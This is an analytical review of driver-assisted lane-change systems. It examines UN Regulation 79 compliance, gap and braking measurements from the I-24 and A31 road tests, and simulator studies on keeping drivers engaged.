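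The curves also give the sideways acceleration, which peaks at about 0.8 m/s² in car D and between 0.3 and 0.4 m/s² in the others. Individual lane changes would peak somewhat higher than a smooth fitted curve. Even so, car D seems to stay well below the 1.5 m/s² that the UN rules allow, so its five-second lane change would probably comply with them.

The totals in the table are longer than the durations the team reported, apparently because the team started timing at the first clear sideways movement and left out the time when the indicator was on but the car was still going straight. At time zero on the study's clock, each fitted curve already has a sideways speed of about 0.2 m/s, and the car has drifted roughly ten centimetres. The rest of the curve takes 4.9 seconds for car D and 6.8 to 8.5 seconds for the others, which agrees with the reported durations.

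If a car 1.9 metres wide starts in the middle of the lane, its tyre is about 0.9 metres from the marking. Based on the curves, the driver then has about 1.9 seconds to react before the tyre reaches the marking in car D, and between 2.7 and 3.2 seconds in the others. Getting the whole car across the marking takes about another 1.5 seconds in car D and 2.3 to 2.6 seconds in the others. Much of the difference between car D and the others lies in the approach to the marking and the settling afterwards.

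For car E, the only one that began lane changes itself, the tyre reaches the lane marking about 2.8 seconds after the drift begins. The car moves less than ten centimetres in the first 1.2 seconds, so a driver who missed the indicator and had to notice the movement would have little more than a second and a half to respond.

### The longer tail in car E

Comparing modes within one car is most useful because it keeps the manufacturer constant. In car E, system-initiated lane changes took unusually long more often than requested ones did. Mattas and colleagues say this is to be expected, since the developer should give the driver time to realise that a lane change is happening.

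That explanation is a conjecture. The team did not measure when drivers noticed, and it reports no statistical test of the difference. The way it timed lane changes also counts against the explanation. The natural way to give a driver notice is to switch the indicator on and wait before moving. If timing starts with the first movement, the measured duration excludes that wait, so extra notice would lengthen it only if the car also moved more slowly.

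Other explanations fit equally well. A driver surprised by the movement might have gripped the wheel and slowed the steering. The lane changes Car E initiated may also have happened in different traffic from those the researchers requested, often to get into position for a test. Comparing lane changes made in similar traffic and timing them from the indicator would help separate these explanations, and a camera on the driver's eyes would show whether the extra time helped the driver.

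Apart from this tail, car E's sideways movement hardly depended on the mode. To measure consistency, Mattas and colleagues took the median sideways speed at each tenth of a second, separately for each car's manual and assisted lane changes. They then added up how far each lane change departed from that median. The total was less than a metre for most assisted lane changes, and most commonly around a metre for manual ones.

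The team found some outliers among the assisted lane changes and suspected that these were manual ones it had mislabelled. It showed that it could remove them by discarding any assisted lane change that departed by more than 1.5 metres. This filter is reasonable, but it would also remove any assisted lane change that really did go oddly, and in those the driver might need to intervene. The study is therefore better evidence of how the systems usually steer than of how often they surprise the driver.

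### Gaps to the car behind

The team tested gaps by having one car change lanes while another of its cars drove close by in the target lane. It then selected every lane change from the week in which another team car was less than 100 metres behind in that lane, which gave 161 lane changes, including manual ones. Only cars A, B and C had enough data, because cars D and E were being used in other experiments during the gap tests, so I-24 provides no gap results for confirmed or system-initiated lane changes.

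Mattas and colleagues judged these lane changes by comparing the gap with the critical distance in the UN rules, simulating how hard the driver behind would have to brake, and measuring how hard that driver actually braked.

On the first measure, both human drivers and assistance systems began some lane changes with less than the critical distance. Car C kept that distance more often than A or B, though none of the cars was required to. The failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving because the researchers deliberately placed cars close behind.

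The UN rules require the critical distance when the front tyre reaches the lane marking, but Mattas and colleagues measured the gap when the car began to move sideways. The fitted curves put that between one and a half and three seconds earlier. If the car behind is faster, the gap keeps shrinking during that time. The team also used the longer of the two UN reaction times throughout, 1.4 seconds instead of 0.4.

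These two choices partly cancel out. Suppose a car doing 100 km/h starts to change lanes 40 metres ahead of a car doing 118 km/h, which is 5 m/s faster. The study's method requires a gap of about 39 metres, so this gap is long enough. Two seconds later, when the first car's tyre reaches the lane marking, the gap is down to 30 metres. The rule requires about 34 metres at that point, even with the shorter reaction time, so the car should not have crossed.

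The study's check is therefore somewhat lenient when the following car is faster and both cars hold their speed. Some lane changes that passed it would fail if the gap were measured at the lane marking, as would all those that failed it. The difference between the two measurements is smaller if the lane-changing car accelerates during the drift. Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) measured the gap at the marking in a later Joint Research Centre road test, reported in *Beyond the Proving Ground*.

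### Simulated and actual braking

A gap shorter than the critical distance is not necessarily dangerous. If two cars are both travelling at 100 km/h and one moves in 20 metres ahead of the other, the gap is 8 metres too short. The driver behind can restore the critical distance in eight seconds by slowing down by 1 m/s, which requires little or no braking.

Mattas and colleagues used the Fuzzy Safety Model to judge how demanding each lane change was. The model simulates how an attentive driver responds when another vehicle enters their lane. Researchers first developed it to distinguish collisions that such a driver could prevent from unavoidable ones. Its name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, so the simulated driver can brake harder as the danger increases.

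The team sorted the results into three levels. A medium case requires the driver behind to brake moderately to keep a safe distance, a hard case requires strong braking to avoid a crash, and an easy case requires neither. Human drivers and assistance systems both produced medium cases. Car C was the least aggressive by a small margin.

One assisted lane change, by car A, counted as hard. The people in the cars involved called it unsafe at the time, and the team did not try to repeat it because the experiment was in real traffic. It was also the only assisted lane change after which the following driver braked harder than 3 m/s², the most braking a lane change may impose under the UN rules.

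Mattas and colleagues argue that the same thing probably happens to car A's owners, because the system behaves predictably. But they showed only that the steering was predictable. Whether a system accepts a gap depends on what its sensors detect and how it estimates the other car's speed. The study did not test whether car A would accept the same gap again. The case shows that the system could carry out a request it should have refused, but not how often it would.

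The I-24 experiment also provides little evidence about how ordinary drivers behave. Mattas and colleagues warn that a driver who relies on the system too much may fail to step in. On I-24, however, the drivers were there to test the systems, and in the gap tests a researcher might request a lane change that most drivers would not. The study could not observe owners failing to check their mirrors.

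After the other assisted lane changes, the following driver either braked at no more than 0.5 m/s², which the team counted as no real braking, or braked calmly, at up to 3 m/s². No real braking was more common behind cars B and C than behind car A. Drivers braked less than the simulation predicted. Mattas and colleagues attributed this to relaxation, in which drivers accept a short gap after another car moves in and widen it gradually.

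Part of the difference may instead be due to the driver behind, who belonged to the same team and was in contact with the other cars, and so may not have been surprised by the lane change. A stranger might have reacted later and braked harder. The published braking results cover only assisted lane changes, so they cannot show whether these caused more braking than manual ones.

The basic UN limit allows gentle braking, so a system that often made the driver behind brake at 1 or 2 m/s² would be acceptable in the requested mode. In the confirmed mode, such frequent braking would need justification, because UNECE adds the aim of causing none. Car D would have been the car to test against that aim.

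Cars A, B and C all made lane changes at the driver's request, but they differed in how much room they left. Comparing the gaps in car A's requested lane changes with those in car D's confirmed ones, for example, would therefore reflect differences between the two manufacturers more than the effect of confirmation. A fair test would compare several modes in one car, with the same software and similar traffic.

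### What could fill the gap

Some of the missing data may already exist, because this stretch of I-24 is a permanent traffic laboratory. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), 276 cameras on 110-foot poles cover 4.2 miles of road, and software extracts each vehicle's path from the video. Cars D and E changed lanes in front of ordinary traffic that week, and Mattas and colleagues suggest using the footage to measure the gaps between these cars and the vehicles behind. The drivers of those vehicles would be members of the public who knew nothing about the experiment.

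No such analysis appears to have been published since. Cellina and colleagues ran new trials of a driver-requested system on a French motorway and included the refused requests that the I-24 study had left out. The Joint Research Centre presented a summary of its tests of Level 2 cars to the UN task force on driver assistance in April 2025, according to a GlobalAutoRegs document list. The summary's title does not indicate whether it included the I-24 lane changes.

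Some gap data on system-initiated lane changes come from a separate experiment in North Carolina. *Introducing the Transitional Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Changing Dataset* (Sharma, He and Chen, 2026) describes 72 lane changes by one type of car on a road with a 45 mph limit. The driver steered into a right-turn-only lane and switched the automation on where the turn markings began. The car recognised the turn lane and moved back to the left by itself. Three other cars travelled in the left lane at about 40 mph, all using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the car in front.

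The car moved in between the first and second of these cars 51 times, ahead of all three 11 times, and between the second and third 10 times. The space between the first and second cars averaged 37 metres. At 40 mph a car travels 18 metres in a second, so the UN rules' one-second margin behind the merging car would take up about half of that space.

Sharma and colleagues describe two of the lane changes in detail. In one, the indicator came on as soon as the driver activated the system, but the car spent four or five seconds adjusting its speed before moving sideways. It then took about five seconds to change lanes. Timing from the first sideways movement, as on I-24, would leave out the first half of this sequence. The car behind slowed by 1.5 m/s. In the other lane change, the car accelerated before matching the speed of the traffic, and the car behind slowed by 2.3 m/s.

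These figures show that a system-initiated lane change can make the following car slow down by roughly a tenth. The experiment included no driver-requested lane changes, so it can't show whether system-initiated ones cause more braking. The car also had to leave a lane that was about to end, and the researchers had chosen its most hurried driving style. A car passing a lorry on a motorway can usually wait for a larger gap.

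### Braking that spreads to the cars behind

A lane change that is safe for the car immediately behind can still disturb traffic further back. Each driver who brakes makes the next one brake, and in dense traffic the disturbance can travel backwards as a wave. In earlier research reviewed by Mattas and colleagues, Mauch and Cassidy studied ten kilometres of motorway and found that, in moderately dense traffic, lane changes were more likely to trigger stop-and-go waves than the way drivers followed one another. Laval and Daganzo showed that a car entering a faster lane acts as a moving bottleneck until it reaches that lane's speed.

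Mattas and colleagues conclude that the calm braking on I-24 was enough to start such waves, but they did not observe one. Their measurements stop at the first car behind, and whether the braking grows or fades farther back depends on how the next few cars respond.

Adaptive cruise control can make a traffic disturbance grow. Engineers call a line of cars string unstable if each car slows down more than the one in front. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews road experiments on this, including a 2019 study by Gunter and colleagues in which every car they tested was string unstable at every setting. The review also reports that longer following distances made lines of cars more stable. An assisted lane change into a tight gap shortens the following distance just as the disturbance begins.

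Human drivers soften the effect of a lane change through relaxation, restoring their gap gradually, as the drivers behind did on I-24. A cruise control system that tries to restore its set distance immediately would brake harder after the same lane change. *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change Disruptions* describes a way to add relaxation to such a system. Its developers tested the method in simulations and on the road in a 2019 Honda Civic. In the simulations, the method reduced speed changes for both the car moving in and the cars behind, and traffic flowed faster after a bottleneck.

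Drivers may also respond differently to an automated car. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies of Waymo's driverless cars. The first found that these cars took longer to change lanes than human drivers and left larger gaps in front and behind, which should make the lane change easier for surrounding drivers. The second studied the human drivers behind and found a higher risk of a rear-end collision when the car changing lanes was driverless. These results may not carry over to partial automation, where a driver supervises the car, but they are a reason to measure what the following driver does instead of inferring it from how gently the car in front changes lanes.

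## The A31 experiment: does the car refuse an unsafe request?

Under Regulation 79, a system that changes lanes on request must suppress the lane change if a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane is closer than the critical distance. The I-24 data covered only lane changes that went ahead, so they could not show how well the systems refuse unsafe requests.

Cellina and colleagues tested whether a car refuses an unsafe request in March 2026, on the French A31 motorway between Dijon and Nancy. A driver requested lane changes while a second car approached from behind at planned speeds and distances. The test car, a production model approved under Regulation 79, completed 18 of 27 requested lane changes and suppressed nine. The gap was below the critical distance in six of the completed lane changes.

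### Why the team tested on a motorway

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) allows driver-requested lane changes only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists, physically separate opposing traffic and have at least two lanes in the direction of travel. The car must confirm by two independent means that it is on such a road. Manufacturers therefore often geofence the function, restricting it to selected stretches of road. These don't include proving grounds, so testers need the manufacturer's help to switch the function on there.

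That is a problem for market surveillance, in which authorities check vehicles already on sale, but not for type approval, when the manufacturer wants the test to happen. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it newly registers, and requires the European Commission to run its own tests. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* (2022), the centre carries out the Commission's vehicle safety tests, which explains its interest in a method that works without the manufacturer.

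The law entitles the Commission to the data and settings needed to repeat an approval test, so geofencing does not completely rule out testing on a proving ground. But requesting them tells the manufacturer which function the Commission is examining, and a car prepared for a track may behave slightly differently from one sold to customers. On the A31, the team could use the function as any owner would.

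The A31 paper demonstrates the method on one car and does not name the make or model. When the Commission publishes official compliance findings, it has to identify the manufacturer, and its tests have to use statistically relevant samples, so one car would not be enough.

### Three cars and a laser scanner

The test car drove at a steady speed on adaptive cruise control. A support car followed in the same lane, using its own cruise control to stay a fixed distance behind and keeping other traffic out of the experiment. A third car approached faster in the adjacent lane. When it drew level with the support car, the driver of the test car switched on the indicator. The support car therefore marked how far back the approaching car was at that moment, for example 40 metres.

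The team planned three distances for each combination of speeds, some close to the critical distance, and repeated several of the more critical combinations. Speeds ran from 100 to 130 km/h and distances from 20 to 60 metres.

The approaching car carried a LiDAR scanner on its roof, which measured distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software picked out the vehicles in the scan and estimated each one's position, speed and size ten times a second. Researchers usually make such measurements using satellite positioning with a correction signal, which is accurate to centimetres but needs a clear view of the sky and good reception. On the A31, both cars had centimetre-accurate satellite positions at the same time in only 2.3 per cent of the data, so the team used that portion to check the LiDAR measurements and based the results on LiDAR.

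Safety depends on the gap when the car crosses the lane marking, and triggering the request at the right distance did not determine that gap. The 2018 text of Regulation 79 requires the car to reach the marking three to five seconds after the driver's command. The delay varied on the A31, and the driver doesn't control it, so the same request can be acceptable or not. If the test car is doing 120 km/h and the other car is 45 metres behind, doing 130 km/h, the gap after three seconds is about 37 metres, just over the critical distance of 36. After five seconds it is 31 metres, and the car should refuse.

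### What happened to the 27 requests

Three of the 18 completed lane changes took place beyond the LiDAR's range, which leaves 15 with a measured gap. Nine of these gaps met the critical distance and six fell short. Cellina and colleagues report the six as 33 per cent of all 18 completed lane changes, but they are 40 per cent of the 15 with a measured gap. Neither figure estimates how often this happens to owners, because the team chose requests near the limit and repeated the awkward ones.

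The six runs with shortfalls are all numbered 10 or 16, with different letters added that appear to mark repeats of the same planned speeds and distance. If so, all six come from two combinations, which makes them weaker evidence that the problem is widespread but better evidence that it is repeatable. The A31 car accepted short gaps again and again, whereas the I-24 team never repeated car A's one hard case.

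The nine refusals are harder to interpret, because a refusal doesn't prove that the system judged the gap correctly. In several, the approaching car was too close and the system correctly refused. In at least one, run 14, the gap appears to have been long enough, and the car did change lanes in run 14b, presumably a repeat. Cellina and colleagues suggest that the driver monitoring or an overcautious system could explain such refusals. Regulation 79 also requires the system to suppress the lane change if the driver isn't holding the wheel, if the system loses the lane markings or if the crossing has not begun within five seconds.

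When the car refuses to change lanes, there is no gap at the crossing to measure, so deciding whether the refusal was necessary takes some judgement. The paper lists run 7 as both necessary and unnecessary.

### How far to trust the six

The LiDAR's errors had a standard deviation of 0.83 metres for position and 1.40 km/h for speed. Three of the six shortfalls, all from combination 16, exceeded three standard deviations, which the team reports as 99 per cent confidence. For distance alone, three standard deviations is about 2.5 metres. The other three shortfalls exceeded two standard deviations but not three.

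Speed errors matter little when two cars travel at nearly the same speed, because the critical distance is then close to the one-second margin and hardly depends on the speed difference. An error of 4.2 km/h (three standard deviations) in the follower's speed changes the critical distance by less than a metre if the speeds match, compared with almost four metres if the follower is 30 km/h faster.

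A bigger weakness is that the team marked the moment of crossing by hand from video, to the nearest second. If the follower is gaining at 5 km/h, a one-second mistake changes the gap by 1.4 metres. At 20 km/h it changes the gap by 5.6 metres, which could make a compliant lane change look like a violation, or the reverse. All six shortfalls involved small speed differences, where a timing mistake changes the gap least. The team says its 99 per cent figure allows for timing as well as position.

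A standard deviation also measures only scatter. If the software consistently placed the test car's rear bumper half a metre too near, every gap would be half a metre short, and repeating the runs would not reveal it. The three strongest cases would probably still hold despite an error of that size, but the three weaker ones might not.

The approaching car was also on adaptive cruise control, which began to slow it as soon as the test car drifted towards the marking. It was therefore gaining more slowly than planned by the time the test car's tyre reached the marking. This does not invalidate the six shortfalls, since the rule uses the speeds at the crossing. The speed limit also restricted the experiment, because a follower that keeps to 130 km/h can gain on a test car travelling at 120 km/h by no more than 10 km/h. The A31 runs therefore test slow approaches much better than fast ones,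 and the absence of shortfalls at large speed differences is only mildly reassuring.

### Why a slow approach might slip through

Cellina and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the vehicle behind is faster. When the speeds are similar, the follower hardly needs to brake, but the one-second margin still applies. They suggest the system may fail to detect the threshold in this case.

This could happen, for example, if the software judges danger mainly by how hard the car behind would have to brake. Suppose a car doing 110 km/h changes lanes 25 metres ahead of another, whose driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds.

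| Follower faster by | Critical distance | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 31 m | none |
| 5 km/h | 31 m | 0.04 m/s² |
| 10 km/h | 33 m | 0.2 m/s² |
| 20 km/h | 38 m | 0.7 m/s² |

Every lane change in the table breaks the rule, but none requires the following car to brake firmly to avoid a collision. A system that judges safety by how hard the following car must brake would allow them all. The test car may use such a system, but this is a guess, since nobody outside the company has described the software. An error in the car's distance sensors could produce the same result.

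The people in the cars did not find any of the six lane changes dangerous. They were testers who knew what was coming, but the calculations support their judgement of the lane changes themselves. The gap matters more in the seconds afterwards, because if the car that has just moved in brakes hard, the driver behind has only that gap in which to react. At 110 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 0.8 seconds.

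According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, carmakers proposed adding a tolerance to the definition of a critical situation, which would have excused small shortfalls. The industry's representative withdrew that part in February 2021, and the UN working party adopted the rest.

### One abort test, below 100 km/h

Cellina and colleagues explain that approval had not caught the problem because it requires only one test in which the car must abort a lane change due to traffic. That test takes place on a proving ground, with the car travelling at less than 100 km/h.

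The United Nations rules set the speed of the suppression test at 10 km/h above the lowest speed at which the system may change lanes. With the shortest permitted sensor range, 55 metres, that lowest speed is about 85 km/h, so the test takes place at about 95 km/h. A longer sensor range lowers both speeds.

The test also leaves the surrounding traffic largely unspecified. It covers six reasons for suppression, five of which concern the driver's actions or the car's speed. The sixth is that the lane change has not started within five seconds. The text mentions a vehicle at a critical distance only as an example of why that might happen, and doesn't specify the gap or the vehicle's speed. A system can therefore pass by refusing when another car is obviously too close, even if it would not refuse at 30 metres when the minimum gap is 33.

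The rule applies at every speed at which the system works. The manufacturer has to show compliance across that range, but documents can be enough. The six A31 lane changes therefore happened in conditions where the car had to comply but no track test was required to check that it did. A second abort test at motorway speed, with a following vehicle only slightly faster and a gap just under the limit, would cover these conditions.

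Systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit have a similar problem. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that road tests by Thatcham Research exposed a gap in how Britain and Europe evaluate these systems for approval.

### Two safeguards that depend on each other

In a driver-requested lane change, the driver should not ask to move into a bad gap, and the car should refuse if the driver asks anyway. The A31 team deliberately removed the driver's judgment as a safeguard by making requests on cue, so the experiment shows how well the car's refusal works alone.

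Even when the driver is careful, the car needs to be able to refuse a lane change, because it crosses several seconds after the driver looks and the traffic may have changed by then. The driver's check is also needed, because the car's sensors have a limited range and its software can accept gaps that it should reject, as it did on the A31.

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver requests a lane change into too small a gap once in 1,000 requests, and that the car wrongly accepts one in ten of these. The result is one bad lane change in 10,000 requests. Mattas and colleagues raised the risk that drivers come to over-rely on the refusal. If a driver does so and stops checking the mirror, unsafe requests might rise to one in 100. Bad lane changes would then rise to one in 1,000, even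 though the car still wrongly accepts only one in ten unsafe requests.

Refusals may encourage that trust. A driver who sees the car refuse a few obviously bad requests could reasonably conclude that it checks every gap. Regulation 79 requires the car to signal that it has suppressed a lane change, using a visual warning and a sound or vibration, but does not require it to give the reason. An unexplained refusal when the lane looks clear could make the driver trust the system less, or lead them to steer across by hand.

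Even a driver who isn't complacent might miss the same hazard as the car. A vehicle 25 metres behind that is barely gaining looks harmless in a mirror, and the testers' reaction suggests that many drivers would have approved of these gaps. If so, the driver's check adds least in the situation where the A31 car's check failed.

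## Simulator experiments on keeping the driver involved

On the A31, testers requested lane changes on cue, so the driver's judgement played no part. In a driving simulator, researchers can instead keep the car and the traffic the same and vary only what the driver has to do. A University of Leeds team published such a study of lane changes in 2018, and a team from the University of Groningen and BMW published another in 2021. Both studies simulated conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the car drives itself within set limits and the driver must take over when asked.

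### Overtaking in Leeds

In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) tested 29 drivers aged 21 to 60 in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome. Each participant drove a simulated three-lane British motorway three times. Twelve times per drive, a vehicle doing 50 mph moved into the middle lane about 180 metres ahead of the participant's car, which was doing 70 mph. The participant had to overtake it and then return to the middle lane.

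In one drive, the drivers did everything by hand. In another, partial automation kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance but could not overtake, so drivers had to take back control by pressing a button or a pedal, or by turning the steering wheel more than two degrees. In the third, conditional automation overtook when the driver moved the indicator lever, so the lane change was driver-requested. The experiment included no driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes.

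Drivers who had to take back control switched on the indicator 7.1 seconds after the slow vehicle appeared, compared with 6.0 seconds in manual driving and 5.9 seconds when drivers used the indicator to request a lane change. Drivers taking back control were also closer to the vehicle ahead than those requesting a lane change, with gaps of 2.98 and 3.29 seconds, a difference of about ten metres at 70 mph. The gap in manual driving, 3.16 seconds, did not differ significantly from either.

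Drivers were neither hastier nor slower when they requested a lane change than when they made it themselves, but taking back control delayed them by about a second. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers used the second to understand the traffic and the system, or perhaps simply to move their hands and feet into position. The delay did not make the overtaking more urgent, probably because the cruise control had already begun to slow the automated cars. In all three drives, the cars would have collided in ten or eleven seconds if neither had changed speed.

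Drivers steered less smoothly after taking back control than in manual driving. Their peak sideways acceleration averaged 0.88 m/s², compared with 0.73, and their speed varied more. The difference in acceleration shrank after about six overtakes but did not disappear, and the difference in speed variation did not shrink. Even the higher average is well below the 1.5 m/s² that UN rules allow an assisted car to add.

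The car's sideways position also varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.45 metres compared with 1.39. This is weak evidence of worse steering, because the 40-second measurement included the overtaking. If the lanes were 3.65 metres apart, the usual figure in Britain, less than one extra second in the outer lane would explain all of the difference.

Part of the rougher steering may come from how drivers switched the automation off. Most did it by turning the wheel, which required a definite tug at the start of the manoeuvre. Madigan and colleagues raise this possibility but conclude that the extra second was too short for drivers to regain full awareness of the situation. They inferred this from the driving and did not measure awareness directly. They left the requested lane changes out of the steering analysis because the car did the steering.

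### Looking before a request

*The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern* (Goncalves, Louw and colleagues, 2020) analyses eye movements from what appears to be the same experiment. Drivers directed about 60 per cent of their fixations at the road centre in manual driving and about 53 per cent when the car overtook on request. Most of this difference arose during uneventful driving. Once the slow vehicle was ahead, drivers looked at the road centre about equally in all three drives, then looked away from it shortly before changing lanes.

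This supports the idea that a driver who has just decided to overtake will look around, even if the car does the steering. But in the seconds before the lane change, all the manual drivers looked right, towards the mirror and the target lane, compared with about 90 per cent of drivers taking back control and 86 per cent of those requesting a lane change. Goncalves and colleagues give no statistical test of these shares, and a look to the right is not necessarily a mirror check. Still, *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in real traffic, where Tesla drivers glanced sideways more in manual lane changes than in automated ones.

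The overtaking lane in the Leeds simulation was always empty, which made it easy to skip the check. A driver could learn within a few overtakings that no car would be there, although the team found no significant change in looks to the right over the twelve overtakings. Because the lane was empty, the experiment also provides no data on the gap to a car behind.

The two papers also disagree about the instructions. Madigan and colleagues write that drivers had to monitor the road when using the indicator-triggered system, but Goncalves and colleagues write that the team told drivers they did not need to monitor it in either automated drive. If Goncalves and colleagues are right, the drivers looked around before requesting a lane change without being told to, but their inattention between lane changes is weak evidence of how drivers behave when they know they must supervise.

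### Four lane changes and an emergency

In *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tested whether taking part in lane changes helps a driver cope with an emergency later in the ride. The 85 participants were BMW employees who did not work on automation. Each made three rides of about twelve and a half minutes, mostly under conditional automation at 100 km/h. They could answer trivia questions on a tablet beside the wheel whenever they liked.

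Every ride included four lane changes, three to pass a slower vehicle and one at a motorway interchange. When overtaking, the car sounded a chime and showed a message once it was 90 metres behind a vehicle doing 80 km/h, 16 seconds before it would have reached it. The next step differed between the rides:

- **System-initiated:** the message announced a lane change, and the car carried it out.
- **Driver-confirmed:** the message offered a lane change. If the driver took the wheel and pressed the indicator, the car switched to partial automation and changed lanes under the driver's supervision.
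- **Manual:** the message told the driver that a lane change was possible after switching the automation off. The driver then overtook unaided.

Dillmann and colleagues call the first two "automated" and "semi-automated". In the confirmed and manual rides, drivers also had to change back and reactivate the automation, so each overtaking manoeuvre involved much more than approving a proposal.

Near the end of every ride, the vehicle ahead braked hard because of a crash, leaving 4.7 seconds before a collision. An alarm sounded, the steering wheel flashed red and the automation switched off. Of the 214 rides that the team could analyse, drivers avoided the crash by braking in 134 and by changing lanes in 80. The kind of lane change they had made earlier had no detectable effect on that choice.

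| Average | System-initiated | Driver-confirmed | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to first braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Alarm to hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Alarm to hands on wheel | 1.56 s | 1.44 s | 1.41 s |
| Variation in steering angle (standard deviation) | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |
| Fixation time on road and mirrors | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
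| Fixation time on quiz | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |

The statistical model estimated that drivers reached their hardest braking 13.5 per cent sooner after confirmed lane changes, and 17.0 per cent sooner after manual ones, than after system-initiated ones. An estimated 43 per cent of drivers in the system-initiated rides had still not reached their hardest braking after three seconds, compared with 24 per cent in the confirmed rides and 19 per cent in the manual rides. Among drivers who steered around the obstacle, those who had taken part in the earlier lane changes did so more smoothly.

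However, they did not get their hands to the wheel significantly faster, and the minimum time to collision did not differ significantly. Dillmann and colleagues treat the second result as a check that the emergencies were equally severe, but time to collision is also an outcome, and the one most directly related to safety. The drivers braked more firmly and steered more steadily, but the experiment does not show that they stayed further from a crash.

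In the confirmed mode, drivers began braking 0.28 seconds later than in the manual rides, during which a car travels about eight metres at 100 km/h. In the model, their reaction time was also 11.9 per cent longer than in the system-initiated rides. The team had expected the opposite and suggests that drivers were unsure what the semi-automated system would do in an emergency.

The eye-tracking figures cover only the periods between lane changes, so the benefit outlasted the manoeuvre. In the confirmed and manual rides, drivers spent about six percentage points less of their fixation time on the quiz. They spent a third more time looking at the road and mirrors, but the total was still only about 14 per cent.

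None of the emergencies was a complete surprise, because participants had met the same one in a practice drive. By their last ride, they had already faced it three times. The team also excluded four rides in which the drivers already had their hands on the wheel when the alarm sounded. If taking part in lane changes had encouraged drivers to hold the wheel, excluding these rides removed some of that benefit from the results.

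### Why taking part might help

Dillmann and colleagues base their expectation on how people link seeing with acting. A driver approaching an obstacle sees it grow larger, brakes, sees the effect and adjusts the pressure on the pedal. Repeating this keeps the driver practised at matching that pressure to what they see. Someone who only watches loses that practice and has less reason to look at the road, because nothing they see requires a response. Taking part in lane changes could restore both.

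An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that these two effects depend on each other. Drivers who repeatedly took over control during a 13-minute ride reacted better to a later emergency, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers made them keep their eyes on the road.

If practice with the pedals and steering were the main benefit, manual lane changes should help more than confirmed ones, in which the car still did much of the work. The team predicted that they would, but found no significant difference in hardest braking, steering or gaze. This does not prove that the two modes are equal, but it suggests that something other than practice contributed, perhaps the need to put the quiz aside every few minutes. To test this, researchers could interrupt some drivers with a task unrelated to driving and see whether their braking improves as much.

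The Leeds eye data also support this. Drivers looked around before overtaking whether or not they were about to steer, which suggests that having to decide makes drivers look at the road. However, the driver made the decision in all three Leeds drives, so the experiment could not show what happens when the car decides. The two studies make it plausible that approving a lane change keeps drivers more involved than only being told about it, but neither isolates the effect of the decision.

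Other research concentrates on steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Drivers whose cars let them make small steering corrections without switching the system off were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The difference may partly reflect who buys which car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers overtook repeatedly against oncoming traffic. In one condition the driver and the car steered together, and in another the driver took control from the car by touching the wheel. The car followed a recorded path in both, so the experiment varied how the driver and the car shared the steering, but not who proposed or approved the manoeuvre.

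Involving the driver more also reduces comfort. Participants in Dillmann's study rated their satisfaction on a scale from −2 to +2, giving 1.26 to system-initiated lane changes, 0.82 to confirmed ones and 0.48 to manual ones. In the Leeds study, 60 per cent preferred the system that overtook on request, and 37 per cent preferred the one that made them take over.

### When the driver must watch the road

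Conditional automation lets the driver look away, which partial automation forbids. Under partial automation, a driver who spent most of the ride on a quiz would repeatedly trigger the prompts that UN rules require after five seconds of looking away. The increase in the share of fixation time on the road, from 10 to 14 per cent, therefore cannot be applied to partial automation, where drivers should be watching the road most of the time.

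The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* reports that drivers have lower attention and situational awareness with Level 2 systems than in manual driving. Involving drivers in lane changes might therefore still help, but the BMW simulator experiment doesn't show how much.

The emergency also differs between Level 3 and partial automation. A Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over, as the BMW simulator did with light and sound. A partially automated car may fail to detect the hazard and give no warning, so the driver has to notice it unaided. The delay in the confirmed rides may also not occur with partial automation, because the BMW system switched between two levels of automation at each lane change, which changed the driver's responsibility. With partial automation, the driver is responsible throughout.

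There is also evidence against the idea that drivers need a physical task. According to a report from VDA, the German carmakers' association, drivers using hands-off partial automation watched the road at least as much as those using hands-on systems, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. VDA argues that glance monitoring can compensate for having free hands. The industry it represents sells hands-off systems, but the report covers partial automation, whereas the BMW drivers took over from Level 3.

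### Pressing a button or looking the right way

In *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann (2026) tested confirmation under partial automation, but at junctions and roundabouts rather than in lane changes. The 124 participants were again BMW employees. Some had to press the accelerator or a button before the car would proceed. For the others, the car proceeded once they had looked in the required directions and the way seemed clear. An experimenter judged their glances. There seems to be no simulator study that directly compares requested, confirmed and system-initiated lane changes, and this is the nearest recent substitute.

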